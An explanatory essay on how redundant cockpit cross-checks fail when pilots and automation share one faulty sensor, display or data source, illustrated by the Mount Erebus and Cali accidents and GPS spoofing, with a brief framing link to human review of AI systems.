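# Faulty Data Shared by Pilots and Automation, and What It Means for Human Checks on AI

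## How cockpit cross-checks work and when a check is independent

Cockpit automation steers an airliner along a chosen path, holds its speed and shows its state to two pilots. Airlines and regulators expect the pilots to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. To do this, the pilots compare one indication with another, which is called a cross-check. A cross-check works when the two indications can go wrong separately. In several accidents since the 1970s they could not, because the automation's wrong value and the pilots' own picture of the flight came from the same sensor, computer or database entry. People who review the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be in a similar position when they see only what the system itself retrieved or reported about a case.

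### What an airliner measures

In cloud or at night the windows offer a crew very little, and nearly everything the pilots learn about speed, height and attitude starts at a sensor. The oldest sensors still in use measure air pressure. A pitot tube, open at the front, catches the oncoming air. A static port, a flush opening in the side of the fuselage, admits the surrounding air undisturbed. The difference between the two pressures gives airspeed. At low speeds the relation is

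pitot pressure − static pressure = ½ × air density × speed²

and at 250 knots near sea level the difference comes to about a tenth of atmospheric pressure.

The altimeter works out altitude from a single measurement, static pressure, which falls by roughly one inch of mercury per 1,000 feet of height near the ground. It also needs the local pressure setting, which the pilots get from a controller or an automated broadcast and dial in.

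Instruments seldom go blank when a pitot tube or static port is blocked. *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, describes what they show instead. If ice or an insect blocks the front of the pitot tube but not its drain hole, the pressure inside leaks away and the airspeed reading drops to zero. If both openings are blocked, the tube traps its pressure, and the airspeed reading rises in a climb and falls in a descent, like an altimeter's, whatever the real speed. A blocked static port freezes the altimeter at the altitude where the blockage happened and holds the vertical speed reading at zero. The airspeed indicator then reads too low above that altitude and too high below it.

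Three other sensors use different physics:

- The angle-of-attack vane is a small hinged fin near the nose that lines itself up with the airflow. It gives the angle between wing and oncoming air, and too large an angle stalls the wing.
- The inertial unit holds gyroscopes and accelerometers. It gives pitch, roll and heading and, by adding up accelerations from a starting position that the crew enters, ground speed and location. It needs no outside air.
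- The radio altimeter bounces a radio signal off the surface and times the echo. It works only near the ground, typically below about 2,500 feet.

The basic ground proximity warning system combines the radio altimeter's height reading with the rate of descent and the position of the landing gear and flaps, and sounds an alarm when the combination is dangerous. It measures straight down and has no terrain map, so it can't warn of a steep mountainside ahead until the ground beneath the aircraft begins to rise.

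The air data computer turns readings from the pressure sensors into airspeed, altitude and related values. It supplies these to the pilots' displays, the autopilot, the engine controls, the ground proximity warning and the transponder, the radio that sends the aircraft's altitude to air traffic control. Errors spread through the same connections. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* gives the example of a faulty angle-of-attack reading, which can also distort the calculated airspeed and altitude because the computers use the angle to calculate them.

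Each pilot has two main screens. The primary flight display shows attitude in the middle, airspeed on a vertical tape to the left and altitude on another to the right. It also shows the flight director, a pair of bars indicating the pitch and roll the computer recommends. The navigation display shows the route as a map. A small standby instrument near the centre of the panel gives its own speed, altitude and attitude readings in case the main screens fail or disagree.

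| Value | Where it comes from | What else the same fault can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Pitot tube and static port | Autopilot, engine controls, stall and overspeed protection |
| Altitude | Static port and pressure setting | Vertical speed, airspeed, the altitude on the controller's screen |
| Pitch and roll | Inertial unit | Heading, ground speed, flight director |
| Angle of attack | Vane | Stall warning, corrections to airspeed and altitude |
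| Height above ground | Radio altimeter | Ground proximity warning, automatic landing |

### Comparing the readings

The simplest cross-check compares the captain's instruments with the first officer's. During the take-off roll, one pilot calls out a fixed speed, commonly 80 or 100 knots, and the other confirms that the second display shows the same. In the air, the comparison also includes the standby instrument. Boeing's *767 Operations Manual* (1999) includes a checklist for unreliable airspeed that has the crew compare the captain's, first officer's and standby readings. It also lists messages that may accompany the fault, including alerts that the two airspeeds or the two altitudes disagree. Boeing classes the checklist as "unannunciated", meaning that no single message prompts the crew to use it, so they have to suspect the airspeed before they open it.

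With three readings, pilots can look for the odd one out. Code7700's *Case Study Birgenair 301*, an analysis for working pilots of one of the two Boeing 757 losses of 1996, offers a rule of thumb: where three altimeters use different pitot-static systems, the standby often breaks the tie, and the crew should go with the majority. The rule depends on the systems being different, and that condition can lapse without anyone noticing. On the Airbus A330, the captain's probes feed one air data unit, the first officer's a second and the standby probes a third. The standby instrument computes speed without these units, but it uses the same probes as the third. If the first officer's display fails and the crew switches it to the third unit, the three displayed speeds come from only two sets of probes. The first officer's speed and the standby speed will then match closely even if ice has filled the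 standby probe.

Pilots can also check airspeed against pitch and thrust. In level flight, an aircraft of known weight and altitude settles at a predictable speed for a given nose attitude and engine power, and Boeing's checklist refers crews to a table of these values. Gyroscopes measure attitude and sensors in the engines measure power, so a blocked pitot tube affects neither. Some newer aircraft compute a similar estimate from angle of attack and weight. The pitch and thrust check is coarse, though, and takes time to settle. Boeing also warns in the checklist that altitude, vertical speed and the computed thrust limits may be wrong along with the airspeed, so pilots should set power from the table rather than the computed limit.

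Controllers can provide an independent check on airspeed. Radar measures an aircraft's position from outside, which gives its ground speed, and this can be compared with the airspeed reading after allowing for wind. But the altitude on the controller's screen comes from the aircraft's own transponder, which gets it from the air data computer. A pilot with a blocked static port who asks the controller for an altitude will therefore hear the aircraft's own wrong figure.

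Computers also make many of these comparisons, faster than any crew, in a process engineers call voting. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but it takes a third to identify which one is wrong, provided that only one has failed. The A330's flight control computers take the median of three airspeeds. If the readings are 250, 252 and 90 knots, the median is 250, and one bad value can't move the median outside the range of the two good ones. If one reading strays too far from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, the computers drop both, and the flight controls revert to a mode with fewer protections.

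The scheme fails if one of those numbers changes. With readings of 90, 92 and 250, the median is 92, and the software discards the only tube that works. Faulty sensors have outvoted working ones on real flights. The A330's designers added a partial defence, a test that triggers the reversion when the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, since no airliner slows that fast. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, Boeing's later software for the 737 MAX similarly tests whether the angle-of-attack vanes move as they should when the nose rises on take-off. Because these tests compare readings with how an aircraft physically behaves, they can expose a fault even when every sensor agrees, but only if engineers anticipated that kind of fault.

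### Common-cause failure

Redundancy owes its good name to multiplication. Take three sensors and suppose, purely for illustration, that each fails once in 10,000 flights. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, all three fail on the same flight with probability

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10¹²

At an assumed 30 million flights a year worldwide, that is once in about 33,000 years. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that strikes all three sensors at once. The triple failure then has probability

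1% × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10⁶

or about thirty flights a year. The independent failures have all but vanished from the sum. A fourth sensor of the same type would not help, because the shared cause would strike it too. Making every sensor ten times more reliable gains a factor of ten, and so does cutting the shared fraction from 1% to 0.1%, which may be a great deal cheaper.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) use the near-synonym "common mode failure" for an event that undermines the assumption that replicated parts are independent. They add that designers typically leave this assumption unstated.

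A shared cause can make probes fail together just by raising each one's chance of failing. Suppose one flight in 100,000 meets dense ice crystals, where each of three probes independently has a one-half chance of blocking. All three then block on about one flight in 800,000. Averaged over every flight, each probe fails only once in 200,000, and an analyst who cubed that average would expect a triple failure once in 8 × 10¹⁵ flights. That estimate is wrong because it averages over good and bad weather before multiplying.

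Software is an extreme case. Identical mechanical parts wear out at different times, but identical programs given the same inputs produce the same results. Ashmore and colleagues point out that running extra copies therefore gives no protection against a fault in the program. One of their examples is a China Airlines A330 that landed at Taipei in June 2020. All three primary flight control computers failed almost together at touchdown, and the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of this type.

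Writing several versions of the same program helps less than one would hope. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. The versions shared more faults than independent mistakes would have produced. Ashmore and colleagues concede that students are not avionics engineers, and a rigorous development process might change the numbers in either direction. Still, people working separately in the experiment made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

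Whether two sources are independent depends on the fault. Two pitot tubes on opposite sides of the nose are independent if a bird strikes one of them, but not if ice in the air affects both. A dissimilar source determines the same quantity using different physics or different data, as the radio altimeter does for height. This protects the crew against causes of failure that nobody listed in advance.

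### When the display is the only evidence

A pilot's judgement sits at the end of a chain:

true state → sensor value → display → judgement

Suppose that the display is the pilot's only evidence about the true state. Then, once the display is known, the judgement adds nothing. In the notation of probability,

P(true state | display, judgement) = P(true state | display)

This is because the pilot would react the same way to a display of 250 knots whether the aircraft was flying at 250 or 180 knots, so the reaction cannot help anyone tell which speed is correct.

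Suppose, again for illustration, that the airspeed display is badly wrong on one flight in 10,000. If the pilot looks only at that display and finds nothing amiss, the chance that it is wrong is still one in 10,000. Now let the pilot also check a second source, pitch and thrust, and suppose that these would happen to fit a wrong airspeed only 5% of the time. If they fit, the chance of a wrong display falls to about one in 200,000. But if half of the faults that spoil the airspeed also spoil the second source so that it matches, the chance falls only to about one in 19,000, roughly ten times higher than with an independent check.

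A pilot's skill matters in the last link, between display and judgement. A good pilot misreads the display less often, and a second pilot catches some of the remaining misreadings, which prevents accidents. But if the display is all they have to go on, neither can make the judgement more accurate than the display. When an experienced captain distrusts a speed that a novice would accept, the captain is using other information, such as that the nose is too high for that speed or that this aircraft never reaches it at this weight. Pilots rarely depend on one display alone, because cockpits hold dozens of indications. The limit matters when the same fault affects the other indications, or when nobody looks at them in time.

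There are, then, only a few ways to catch a faulty display:

- The pilot can consult a source that the fault has not touched.
- The pilot can notice a conflict with physics or with other displays, such as an altimeter that stands still while the nose is high and the engines are at climb power.
- The pilot can draw on prior knowledge. Before leaving Dallas Love Field, in an example of the FAA's, a pilot sets the current pressure and compares the altimeter with the field's known elevation of 487 feet.

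Control rooms on the ground have the same problem. Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes*, a December 2024 blog post about software operations, uses the safety researcher Richard Cook's idea of a "line of representation", which means that operators see and touch only screens and switches, never the system below them. Its main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators took an unlit lamp to mean that it was closed, but the lamp only showed whether the valve's solenoid had power. A temperature gauge downstream was an independent source that could have exposed the error, because hot water was escaping past it. The gauge was behind a seven-foot panel and nobody had trained the operators to use it, so it did not help them for hours.

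Regulators are correspondingly wary of relying on the crew. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, which aviation authorities from Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada produced between 2022 and 2025, covers single design mistakes that defeat several supposedly independent elements. According to the document, crew intervention has "generally limited value" as a justification for leaving such a weakness in a design. The crew would have to detect the condition and correct it in time, without exceptional skill, and a manufacturer can hardly validate the crew's response to an effect it has not foreseen. This judgement concerns design errors in critical systems such as flight controls, and it applies only partly to an iced-up probe, for which crews have a checklist. They must still detect the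 problem and have time to respond.

### Sensor, display, stored data

Pilots and automation can share a sensor, a computed display, or a piece of stored data, and the remedy differs in each case.

When a shared sensor gives a wrong reading, the pilot and every computer that uses it may work perfectly and still be misled. Only a measurement from another source helps, preferably one that uses different physics. For example, airspeed can be checked against pitch and thrust, and pressure altitude against radio height.

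A shared computed display can mislead pilots when a faulty calculation uses good measurements, or when one calculation feeds what look like two separate displays. The A330's two flight directors normally use separate guidance computers. If one computer drops out, the bars on both sides show the other's guidance, so the pilots' agreement about where the bars point reflects only one computer's calculation. Pilots can instead check the raw values behind the bars, or a calculation that a different computer makes in a different way. The Certification Management Team is quite strict about how different that calculation must be, and does not count rewriting the same requirement in another format as independence. Using two compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, protects against a fault in one compiler but not against a mistake in the source code itself. A monitor is useful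 only if the error it is meant to detect cannot also disable it.

Shared stored data can be wrong even when every sensor and computer is working. A common example is the altimeter's pressure setting. In another of the FAA's examples, a pilot approaches Abilene, Texas, with the altimeter still set for Mineral Wells, a town passed earlier. The setting is a quarter of an inch too high, so the aircraft flies about 250 feet lower than the altimeter shows. If a crew of two makes this mistake on all three of its altimeters, all three show the same wrong altitude. Errors in route coordinates, chart values or the briefing that both pilots read before departure can go unnoticed in the same way. A second sensor helps only if it measures against the ground itself, as the radio altimeter does. Otherwise, the crew has to check against data obtained separately, such as a new setting from the Abilene tower.

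Whether a shared error does harm depends on what the pilots use the reading for. Altimeters assume a standard temperature, so they read too high in cold air. At −10 °C, an aircraft whose altimeter shows 1,000 feet above the airport may be 100 feet lower. All the aircraft in the area have the same error, which the FAA notes helps keep them vertically separated. The error still reduces their clearance over mountains, because charts give the true altitude of terrain.

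## Navigation data at Mount Erebus (1979) and Cali (1995)

A navigation computer can steer an aircraft accurately to the wrong place. On 28 November 1979, Air New Zealand Flight TE 901, a DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica, flew in clear air into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano, killing all 257 people on board. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, at night, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Investigators found nothing wrong with either aircraft. In both cases the computer was steering towards one point while the pilots believed it was steering towards another.

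### Four positions for one waypoint

The DC-10's computer steered from one waypoint to the next, each defined by a latitude and a longitude. On Air New Zealand's scheduled routes, a cassette loaded these coordinates. The Antarctic flights were unscheduled, so the pilots typed the coordinates in from a printed flight plan, which the airline's ground computer produced on the morning of departure. The last leg south ran from Cape Hallett, on the Antarctic coast, to a waypoint at or near McMurdo Station, the American base at the south-west corner of Ross Island. Mount Erebus is on the same island, between Cape Hallett and the base. McMurdo Sound, to the west, is about 40 miles wide and is flat ice in November.

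That last waypoint had four positions in under three years, according to the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), by the judge Peter Mahon, the sole commissioner.

| Period | Position used | Latitude | Longitude | Last leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1977 | Williams Field, the ice runway | 77°53′ S | 166°48′ E | Across Ross Island |
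| From October 1977 | Radio beacon at McMurdo | 77°51′ S | 166°41′ E | Across Ross Island |
| From about September 1978 | Figures typed into the ground computer | 77°53′ S | 164°48′ E | Down McMurdo Sound |
| 28 November 1979 | Military beacon (TACAN) at McMurdo | 77°53′ S | 166°58′ E | Across Ross Island, into Erebus |

The airline's chief navigator testified that he had entered the 1978 position by mistake. While putting the flight plans on the ground computer, he copied the longitude of Williams Field from an old worksheet and typed 164 degrees instead of 166. He then compared the screen with the worksheet and missed the difference. At that latitude a degree of longitude spans only about 12.6 nautical miles, so the error moved the waypoint about 25 miles west, to a spot near the Dailey Islands at the far end of the Sound.

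Mahon suspected that the waypoint had been moved deliberately, because a track down the Sound kept clear of the volcano, gave better radio contact and matched a diagram that crews received at their briefings. He did not make this a finding because nobody had changed the heading and distance printed for the leg. For 14 months the flight plan still gave 188.9° and 337 miles, although the new waypoint required 191° and 343 miles.

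On 9 November 1979 Captain Jim Collins and First Officer Cassin attended the airline's briefing for Antarctic flights. The papers included a recent flight plan with the longitude 164°48′ E, but no topographical map showing the track. On the evening before the flight, Collins worked at home for up to two hours with maps, an atlas and a ruler. He told his daughters that the aircraft would fly down McMurdo Sound, near its western coast. Mahon concluded that Collins had plotted the track from the briefing's figures.

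Another captain from the same briefing, Simpson, flew south on 14 November. He checked the waypoint against a topographical map and noticed that it lay well to the west of McMurdo Station. When he passed over the military beacon, his instruments showed him about 27 miles to one side of the programmed track. He did not think the position was a mistake, but he suggested that the airline tell crews about the distance. Captain R. T. Johnson, who received his comments, testified that he took them to mean the waypoint should move from the old radio beacon to the military one. Based on the figures Johnson believed were in the computer, this was a shift of 10 minutes of longitude, or 2.1 miles, which was hardly worth mentioning to a crew.

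At about 1:40 a.m. on 28 November, staff typed the new longitude into the ground computer. This moved the waypoint 2°10′, or 27 miles, and nobody told Collins. The crew later typed in 166°58′, which differed in two of its five digits from the 164°48′ given at the briefing, and the DC-10 left at about eight o'clock.

Accounts of the case can seem to contradict each other about direction because the 1978 entry moved the waypoint west and the 1979 change moved it back east. The New Zealand Royal Commission also calls the western position "false" and "incorrect", although it was the safe one and the correction put Mount Erebus on the flight path. The distances depend on the points compared. The original slip was about 25 miles, and the Dailey Islands position was 27 miles from the military beacon. The website erebus.co.nz, whose account is sympathetic to the crew, gives 26 to 28 miles and puts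 the change at 2:10 a.m. Whichever time is right, the airline had about six hours to tell the crew.

### What the crew and the computer had in common

The pilots and the navigation computer both had figures from the airline's ground computer, but the pilots' picture of the route was 19 days older, so they did not share the same wrong number. According to erebus.co.nz, the routine before departure was for one pilot to load the route and for both to check the entries against the printed flight plan. This check could catch a pilot's typing mistake but not a change that airline staff had made overnight, because the entries and the print-out still matched.

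Collins had taken his briefing papers with him, so the older coordinates were very probably on board too, and comparing them with the new ones would have exposed the change at once. But airline pilots told Mahon that the company notified every crew when a standard route changed. The pilots regarded the coordinates as fixed, like the position of an airport.

The navigation system was very accurate. A computer averaged the positions from three inertial units and dropped any unit that malfunctioned. The possible error was 2 nautical miles per hour of flight with one unit, 1.414 with two and 1.153 with three. This error is almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units, as expected when separate errors partly cancel out. After five hours without any correction from the ground, the aircraft struck the mountain only 1.2 miles to the side of its programmed track.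 That track was wrong, and a fourth unit would only have made the aircraft follow it slightly more closely.

"On track" therefore meant that the aircraft's position matched the numbers in the computer. The display of miles remaining had the same limitation. Mahon wrote that the pilots could fix their position exactly by marking the remaining distance on Collins's plotted track, and that a schoolboy could have done it. This works only if the plotted and programmed tracks are the same. The two legs out of Cape Hallett differed by only six miles in length and two degrees in direction, so the miles remaining counted down just as smoothly on either.

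The crew could compare the computer's position with land at two earlier waypoints, the Balleny Islands and Cape Hallett. Both waypoints were correct, so checks there would have confirmed that the inertial units were accurate and strengthened the crew's trust in the last leg, which they had not tested.

The aircraft's present latitude and longitude could have revealed the problem. The navigation panel could also show this position, which the inertial units calculated without using the destination. The middle of McMurdo Sound lies near 165° E, but the aircraft hit the mountain at about 167°27′ E. A pilot who had looked up that longitude in Collins's atlas would have found the aircraft north of Ross Island instead of west of it.

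### Landmarks, radio and radar

About 40 miles from the waypoint, Collins found a large gap in the cloud. He took the aircraft off its programmed track and descended through the gap from 17,000 to 3,000 feet in two turns. He then had the computer return the aircraft to the track and descended further. The aircraft was flying level at about 1,500 feet and 260 knots when it struck the slope at 12:50 p.m.

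Passengers' photographs, some taken seconds before the impact, showed clear air for at least 23 miles. The crew saw a black shoreline on each side, about where they expected one, and took the two for Cape Royds and Cape Bernacchi, which face each other across the Sound. They were looking at Cape Tennyson and Cape Bird, on either side of Lewis Bay, with Erebus ahead. These capes were about 23 miles apart, against 32 for the pair in the Sound, but distances are hard to judge in polar conditions, and Cape Bird, which is lower but was nearer, could pass for Cape Bernacchi. According to erebus.co.nz, which goes through the cockpit recording remark by remark, the flight's commentator, the explorer Peter Mulgrew, named one expected landmark after another. The view did not depend on the flight plan, but the plan influenced how the crew interpreted it by telling them which capes to expect.

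The five people on the flight deck saw no mountain directly ahead. The snow-covered slope rose into an unbroken layer of cloud, and the sun was behind the aircraft. In these conditions, called whiteout, a white slope looks level. None of the five remarked on rising ground.

The airfield's radar had a range of 40 miles, and the American controllers had offered to guide the aircraft down through the cloud. The crew accepted, then found a gap in the cloud and reported that they would descend visually. Radar and the VHF radio that pilots use at short range both need a clear line of sight, and Erebus stood between the aircraft and the airfield. Less than a minute before the recording ended, Collins asked whether they had the tower on the radio. Cassin said no and that he would try again. The tower should have been within reach on the track down the Sound, so the silence was evidence that the aircraft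 was not on that track. The evidence was weak, though, because a radio call can fail for many ordinary reasons, and erebus.co.nz says both men sounded puzzled, not anxious.

The crew could get little help from radio beacons. The Americans had withdrawn the beacon that the airline's cloud-descent procedure relied on, and Johnson had told pilots this on 8 November. The DC-10's equipment could measure the distance to the military beacon but not its bearing.

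The controllers might also have noticed the new track before the aircraft arrived. The airline radioed them a shortened flight plan for each trip, and they had plotted the first one of the 1979 season on a map. They were the only people outside the airline in a position to compare the old and new coordinates. Earlier plans gave the last waypoint as coordinates, but the plan for 28 November gave it as "McMurdo", which fitted both the old and new positions. An airline employee testified that this happened because he had typed a symbol into the wrong column.

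A height limit would have protected the aircraft on either track. Officially, crews had to stay above 16,000 feet until they were south of Ross Island, where they could go down to 6,000. Mahon found that the airline's management had known since 1977 that crews flew at 1,500 to 3,000 feet, and its briefing officers had authorised any level that the American controllers approved. The airline had also paid to distribute nearly a million copies of a circular in which a passenger described descending to 3,000 feet.

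### Chippindale, Mahon and the courts

Ron Chippindale, New Zealand's Chief Inspector of Air Accidents, published his report in June 1980. He concluded that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level "toward an area of poor surface and horizon definition" while the crew was unsure of its position, followed by the crew's failure to detect the rising ground. He described the waypoint error but found no evidence that it had misled the crew. He based his view that the crew was uncertain partly on faint remarks from the back of the flight deck. One of them, about conditions being "thick", was addressed to someone called Bert, but nobody on the flight deck had that name. Mahon had the tape replayed in Washington and in Farnborough, England, and judged the remark unintelligible.

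Mahon reported in April 1981 that the dominant cause was the airline's change to the coordinates and its failure to tell the crew. His best evidence was the flight recorder, which showed that Collins had put the aircraft back on its programmed track at low altitude with the mountainside 25 miles ahead. No captain who knew where that track led would have done so. Chippindale agreed under questioning that the crew had been mistaken about their route. He explained that by "no evidence" he had meant that no eyewitness had seen Collins plot the route.

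Mahon's claims about motives were weaker. He called the airline's 2.1-mile explanation a concocted story and believed that someone had deliberately hidden the new coordinates from the American controllers. He also accused airline witnesses of a "litany of lies." In December 1981 New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled that he had not been entitled to make that accusation, and it set aside his order that the airline pay costs. The Privy Council in London dismissed Mahon's appeal in 1983. But according to erebus.co.nz, it added that the airline's executives had known about the low flying and could not call this flight's low altitude inexplicable.

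The courts ruled on whether Mahon had the authority to accuse witnesses of a conspiracy and whether he had treated them fairly. They did not reconsider why the aircraft crashed, so both Mahon's and Chippindale's findings about the cause were left in place. How much the navigation staff knew about the 27-mile change is still disputed, but in every account the crew did not know about it.

### The letter R

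Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow north-south valley, with mountains up to 14,000 feet high on both sides. *Controlled Flight into Terrain, American Airlines Flight 965* (1996), the report by Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the approach from the aircraft's recorders and from memory chips that survived in the navigation computer. The computer was part of the 757's flight management system, which held a worldwide database of beacons and runways. Pilots called up an entry by typing its short identifier.

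The aircraft was coming from Miami, almost two hours late. The captain had landed at Cali before, but the first officer, who was flying, had not. They had prepared to pass the airport and land towards the north. At 21:36 the controller offered them a straight-in landing towards the south, and the two pilots agreed within four seconds. The first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down", and the crew extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag. They had to find a new chart, read it and set up a new approach during a steep descent.

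A minute earlier, the captain had misunderstood a clearance and entered a course direct to the beacon at Cali. The software then deleted every point in between from the route, including the Tulua beacon, where the new approach began. The crew passed Tulua without noticing.

The new approach led to Rozo, a radio beacon close to the runway, which the chart marked with the letter R. What followed took only a few keystrokes:

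1. The captain asked the controller for permission to fly direct to Rozo, and the controller agreed.
2. One of the pilots typed R into the computer.
3. The computer listed twelve beacons with that identifier, starting with the nearest. Rozo was not on the list, because the database stored it as ROZO. The first entry was Romeo, a beacon at Bogotá.
4. When the pilot selected Romeo, the map display drew a dashed white line towards it. The line ran off the edge of the map to the east-northeast.
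5. The pilot pressed the key to execute the change. The line became solid magenta and the aircraft turned left, towards Bogotá.

Aeronautica Civil states that Romeo is 132 miles from Cali, but the coordinates in its report put Romeo 132 miles from Tulua, which the aircraft had just passed, and about 150 miles from Rozo.

Jeppesen Sanderson had supplied both the chart and the database, but the two followed different naming rules. The chart used the identifiers of the Colombian government, which had assigned R to both beacons. The database followed an industry standard, ARINC 424, that does not allow duplicate identifiers within a country. Jeppesen had entered Romeo first because Bogotá is the larger city. When its staff tried to enter Rozo as R, their computer rejected the letter, and the standard called for using the beacon's name instead. Other points on the approach also had two names.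 D-21 and D-16 on the chart, for example, were CF19 and FF19 in the computer.

Pilots traditionally identify a beacon by tuning its frequency and listening for its identifier in Morse code. Even that check could not have distinguished Romeo from Rozo, because both transmitted on 274 kilohertz and sent an R.

American Airlines' procedures should have caught the mistake, because they required pilots to verify a new point's coordinates and get the other pilot's agreement before executing it. The crew did neither, which investigators blamed mainly on time pressure the pilots had created themselves. The map also showed the proposed route as a dashed line, but only until someone pressed the execute key. It then showed a normal magenta line, which pilots had learned to trust.

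### From the turn to the ridge

The aircraft flew east for about a minute, still descending. The first officer asked where they were, and the captain repeatedly tried to find the Tulua beacon through the computer. The beacon was behind them, and the map did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them. According to Aeronautica Civil, airlines had taught their crews that the system either worked or failed completely. Since the screens were working, the pilots could reasonably suppose that their own typing had caused the confusion and that they should try typing again.

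The captain had a better source in front of him, a radio measurement of the plane's distance from a beacon. At 21:40 he used it to tell the controller that they were 38 miles north of Cali, and asked whether they should go to Tulua. Tulua is 43 miles from the same beacon, so by that measurement they had already passed it.

The controller told investigators that the request made no sense to him, but that his English was not good enough to say so. He had no radar, so everything he knew about the aircraft's position came from its crew. The captain and first officer were used to American airspace and seem to have assumed that he could keep them clear of high ground.

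The pilots then turned right, towards the runway's extended centreline. This correction would have been harmless from the normal approach path, but the aircraft was in the next valley, and the turn took it towards a ridge. The approach chart marked high ground only with dots and numbers, and the crew had not opened the area chart.

American had warned its pilots about nearly this situation. In 1992 a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were busy with the flight management system. American used that accident in a course that more than 95% of its pilots attended, and the investigators thought the Cali crew had probably taken the course.

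At 21:41:15 the ground proximity warning sounded. It relied on the radio altimeter, so the mistake with the database did not affect it, but it came very late. The first officer applied full power within two seconds and raised the nose until the stall warning activated. The recording ended 13 seconds after the first alert, with the aircraft near the top of the ridge at about 8,900 feet. Later warning systems look ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain.

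The speedbrakes were still extended. There were few signs of this in the cockpit, American's escape procedure did not mention the speedbrakes, and on the 757 pushing the throttles forward in flight does not retract them. A performance study found that if the crew had retracted them one second into the manoeuvre, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher at the point of impact. With perfect handling as well, it could have been 300 feet higher. The area of uprooted trees began about 250 feet below the crest, so an extra 150 feet would have been enough only if the aircraft had kept climbing steeply. The investigators wrote that the aircraft might well have cleared the trees, but they could not settle the question in a simulator.

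All four probable causes that Aeronautica Civil listed concern the crew: poor planning and use of automation, failure to abandon the approach, loss of awareness of terrain and position, and failure to go back to basic radio navigation. It classed the two naming conventions and the software's deletion of waypoints as contributing factors, alongside the crew's hurry and the speedbrakes. That division seems fair for this flight, because the crew were obviously confused for several minutes and could have climbed away and started again. But any other crew that typed the letter from the chart would have faced the same naming conflict.

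### One label, two places

Both crews relied on a label that fitted two places. In the Erebus crew's briefing, "McMurdo" was the end of a route down the Sound, but on the morning of the flight it was the end of a route across Erebus. At Cali, R stood for Rozo on the chart but Romeo in the computer. Each aircraft's computer plotted a course to its programmed point and correctly showed that the aircraft was following it. Neither the label nor the on-track indication showed the pilots which of the two places they were heading for.

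The Cali crew had a much better chance of noticing the error than the Erebus crew. At Cali the wrong choice produced a line off the edge of the map and a turn of roughly 90 degrees, and a few seconds' look before executing the change would have been enough to catch it. At Erebus the wrong track differed from the right one by two degrees, and the coastline seemed to confirm it. Collins had also plotted his route in advance, as careful pilots do, which made him more confident because his plot accurately showed the older version of the route.

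After the Cali accident, Aeronautica Civil asked for displays that match the charts as closely as possible, notice to airlines of every remaining difference, and one worldwide standard for navigation databases. Boeing had already written software that kept the intermediate waypoints on the screen, but the accident aircraft did not have it. Matching names would have prevented the mistake with R. They would do less to catch a wrong coordinate, because a chart and a database from the same supplier can contain the same error, which a pilot would not find by comparing them.

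In November 1979, Captain Simpson compared the waypoint with a topographical map and a ground beacon, neither of which came from the airline's flight-planning computer, and he found and reported the 27-mile discrepancy. The airline then removed it but left the next crew with an outdated briefing.

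## False satellite positions since 2023

Since late 2023, crews flying near war zones have had the correct route but computers that miscalculate the aircraft's position. In the accidents at Erebus and Cali, the calculated position was right and the destination was wrong. Airliners take their position mainly from navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS system. Armed forces in these regions transmit counterfeit satellite signals, mostly to throw drones off course, and airliners that pick them up calculate a plausible but wrong position or time. Pilots call this spoofing.

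Jamming is cruder than spoofing because it only drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver stops giving a position. On 9 November 2026, about 140 aircraft over the North Sea and nearby countries lost GPS within six seconds of one another, according to Главком's *GPS-сигнал зник у 140 літаків над Європою*. The outage lasted about 19 minutes, crews could switch to backup navigation, and every aircraft landed safely. Cockpits have no alert that tells a crew whether it is facing jamming or spoofing. But according to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, crews usually notice jamming at once, while spoofing can take longer to detect and is therefore riskier.

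### How a receiver accepts a false position

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, which shifts every distance by the same amount:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

A receiver solves for three coordinates and its own clock error, so it needs four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres.

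Receivers use any satellites beyond those needed to calculate a position as a check, and drop one whose distance doesn't fit the rest, much as flight control computers drop an airspeed reading that disagrees with the others. Spoofing equipment defeats this check by imitating a set of satellites whose timings all fit one false position. The equipment needs little power because the real signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak.

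### One false position, many displays

An airliner usually has two satellite receivers with antennas a few metres apart, so both pick up the same false signal. Comparing the receivers can reveal that one is broken but will rarely reveal spoofing.

The flight management system then combines the satellite position with the inertial position and with distances from ground radio beacons. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, warns that some designs give satellite data precedence even when the other sources are valid and accurate. Both pilots' maps use the combined position, so they agree. If the aircraft is on its route but the false position is four miles to the left, the autopilot steers right until the map shows the aircraft back on the route, which puts the real aircraft four miles to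 the right of it.

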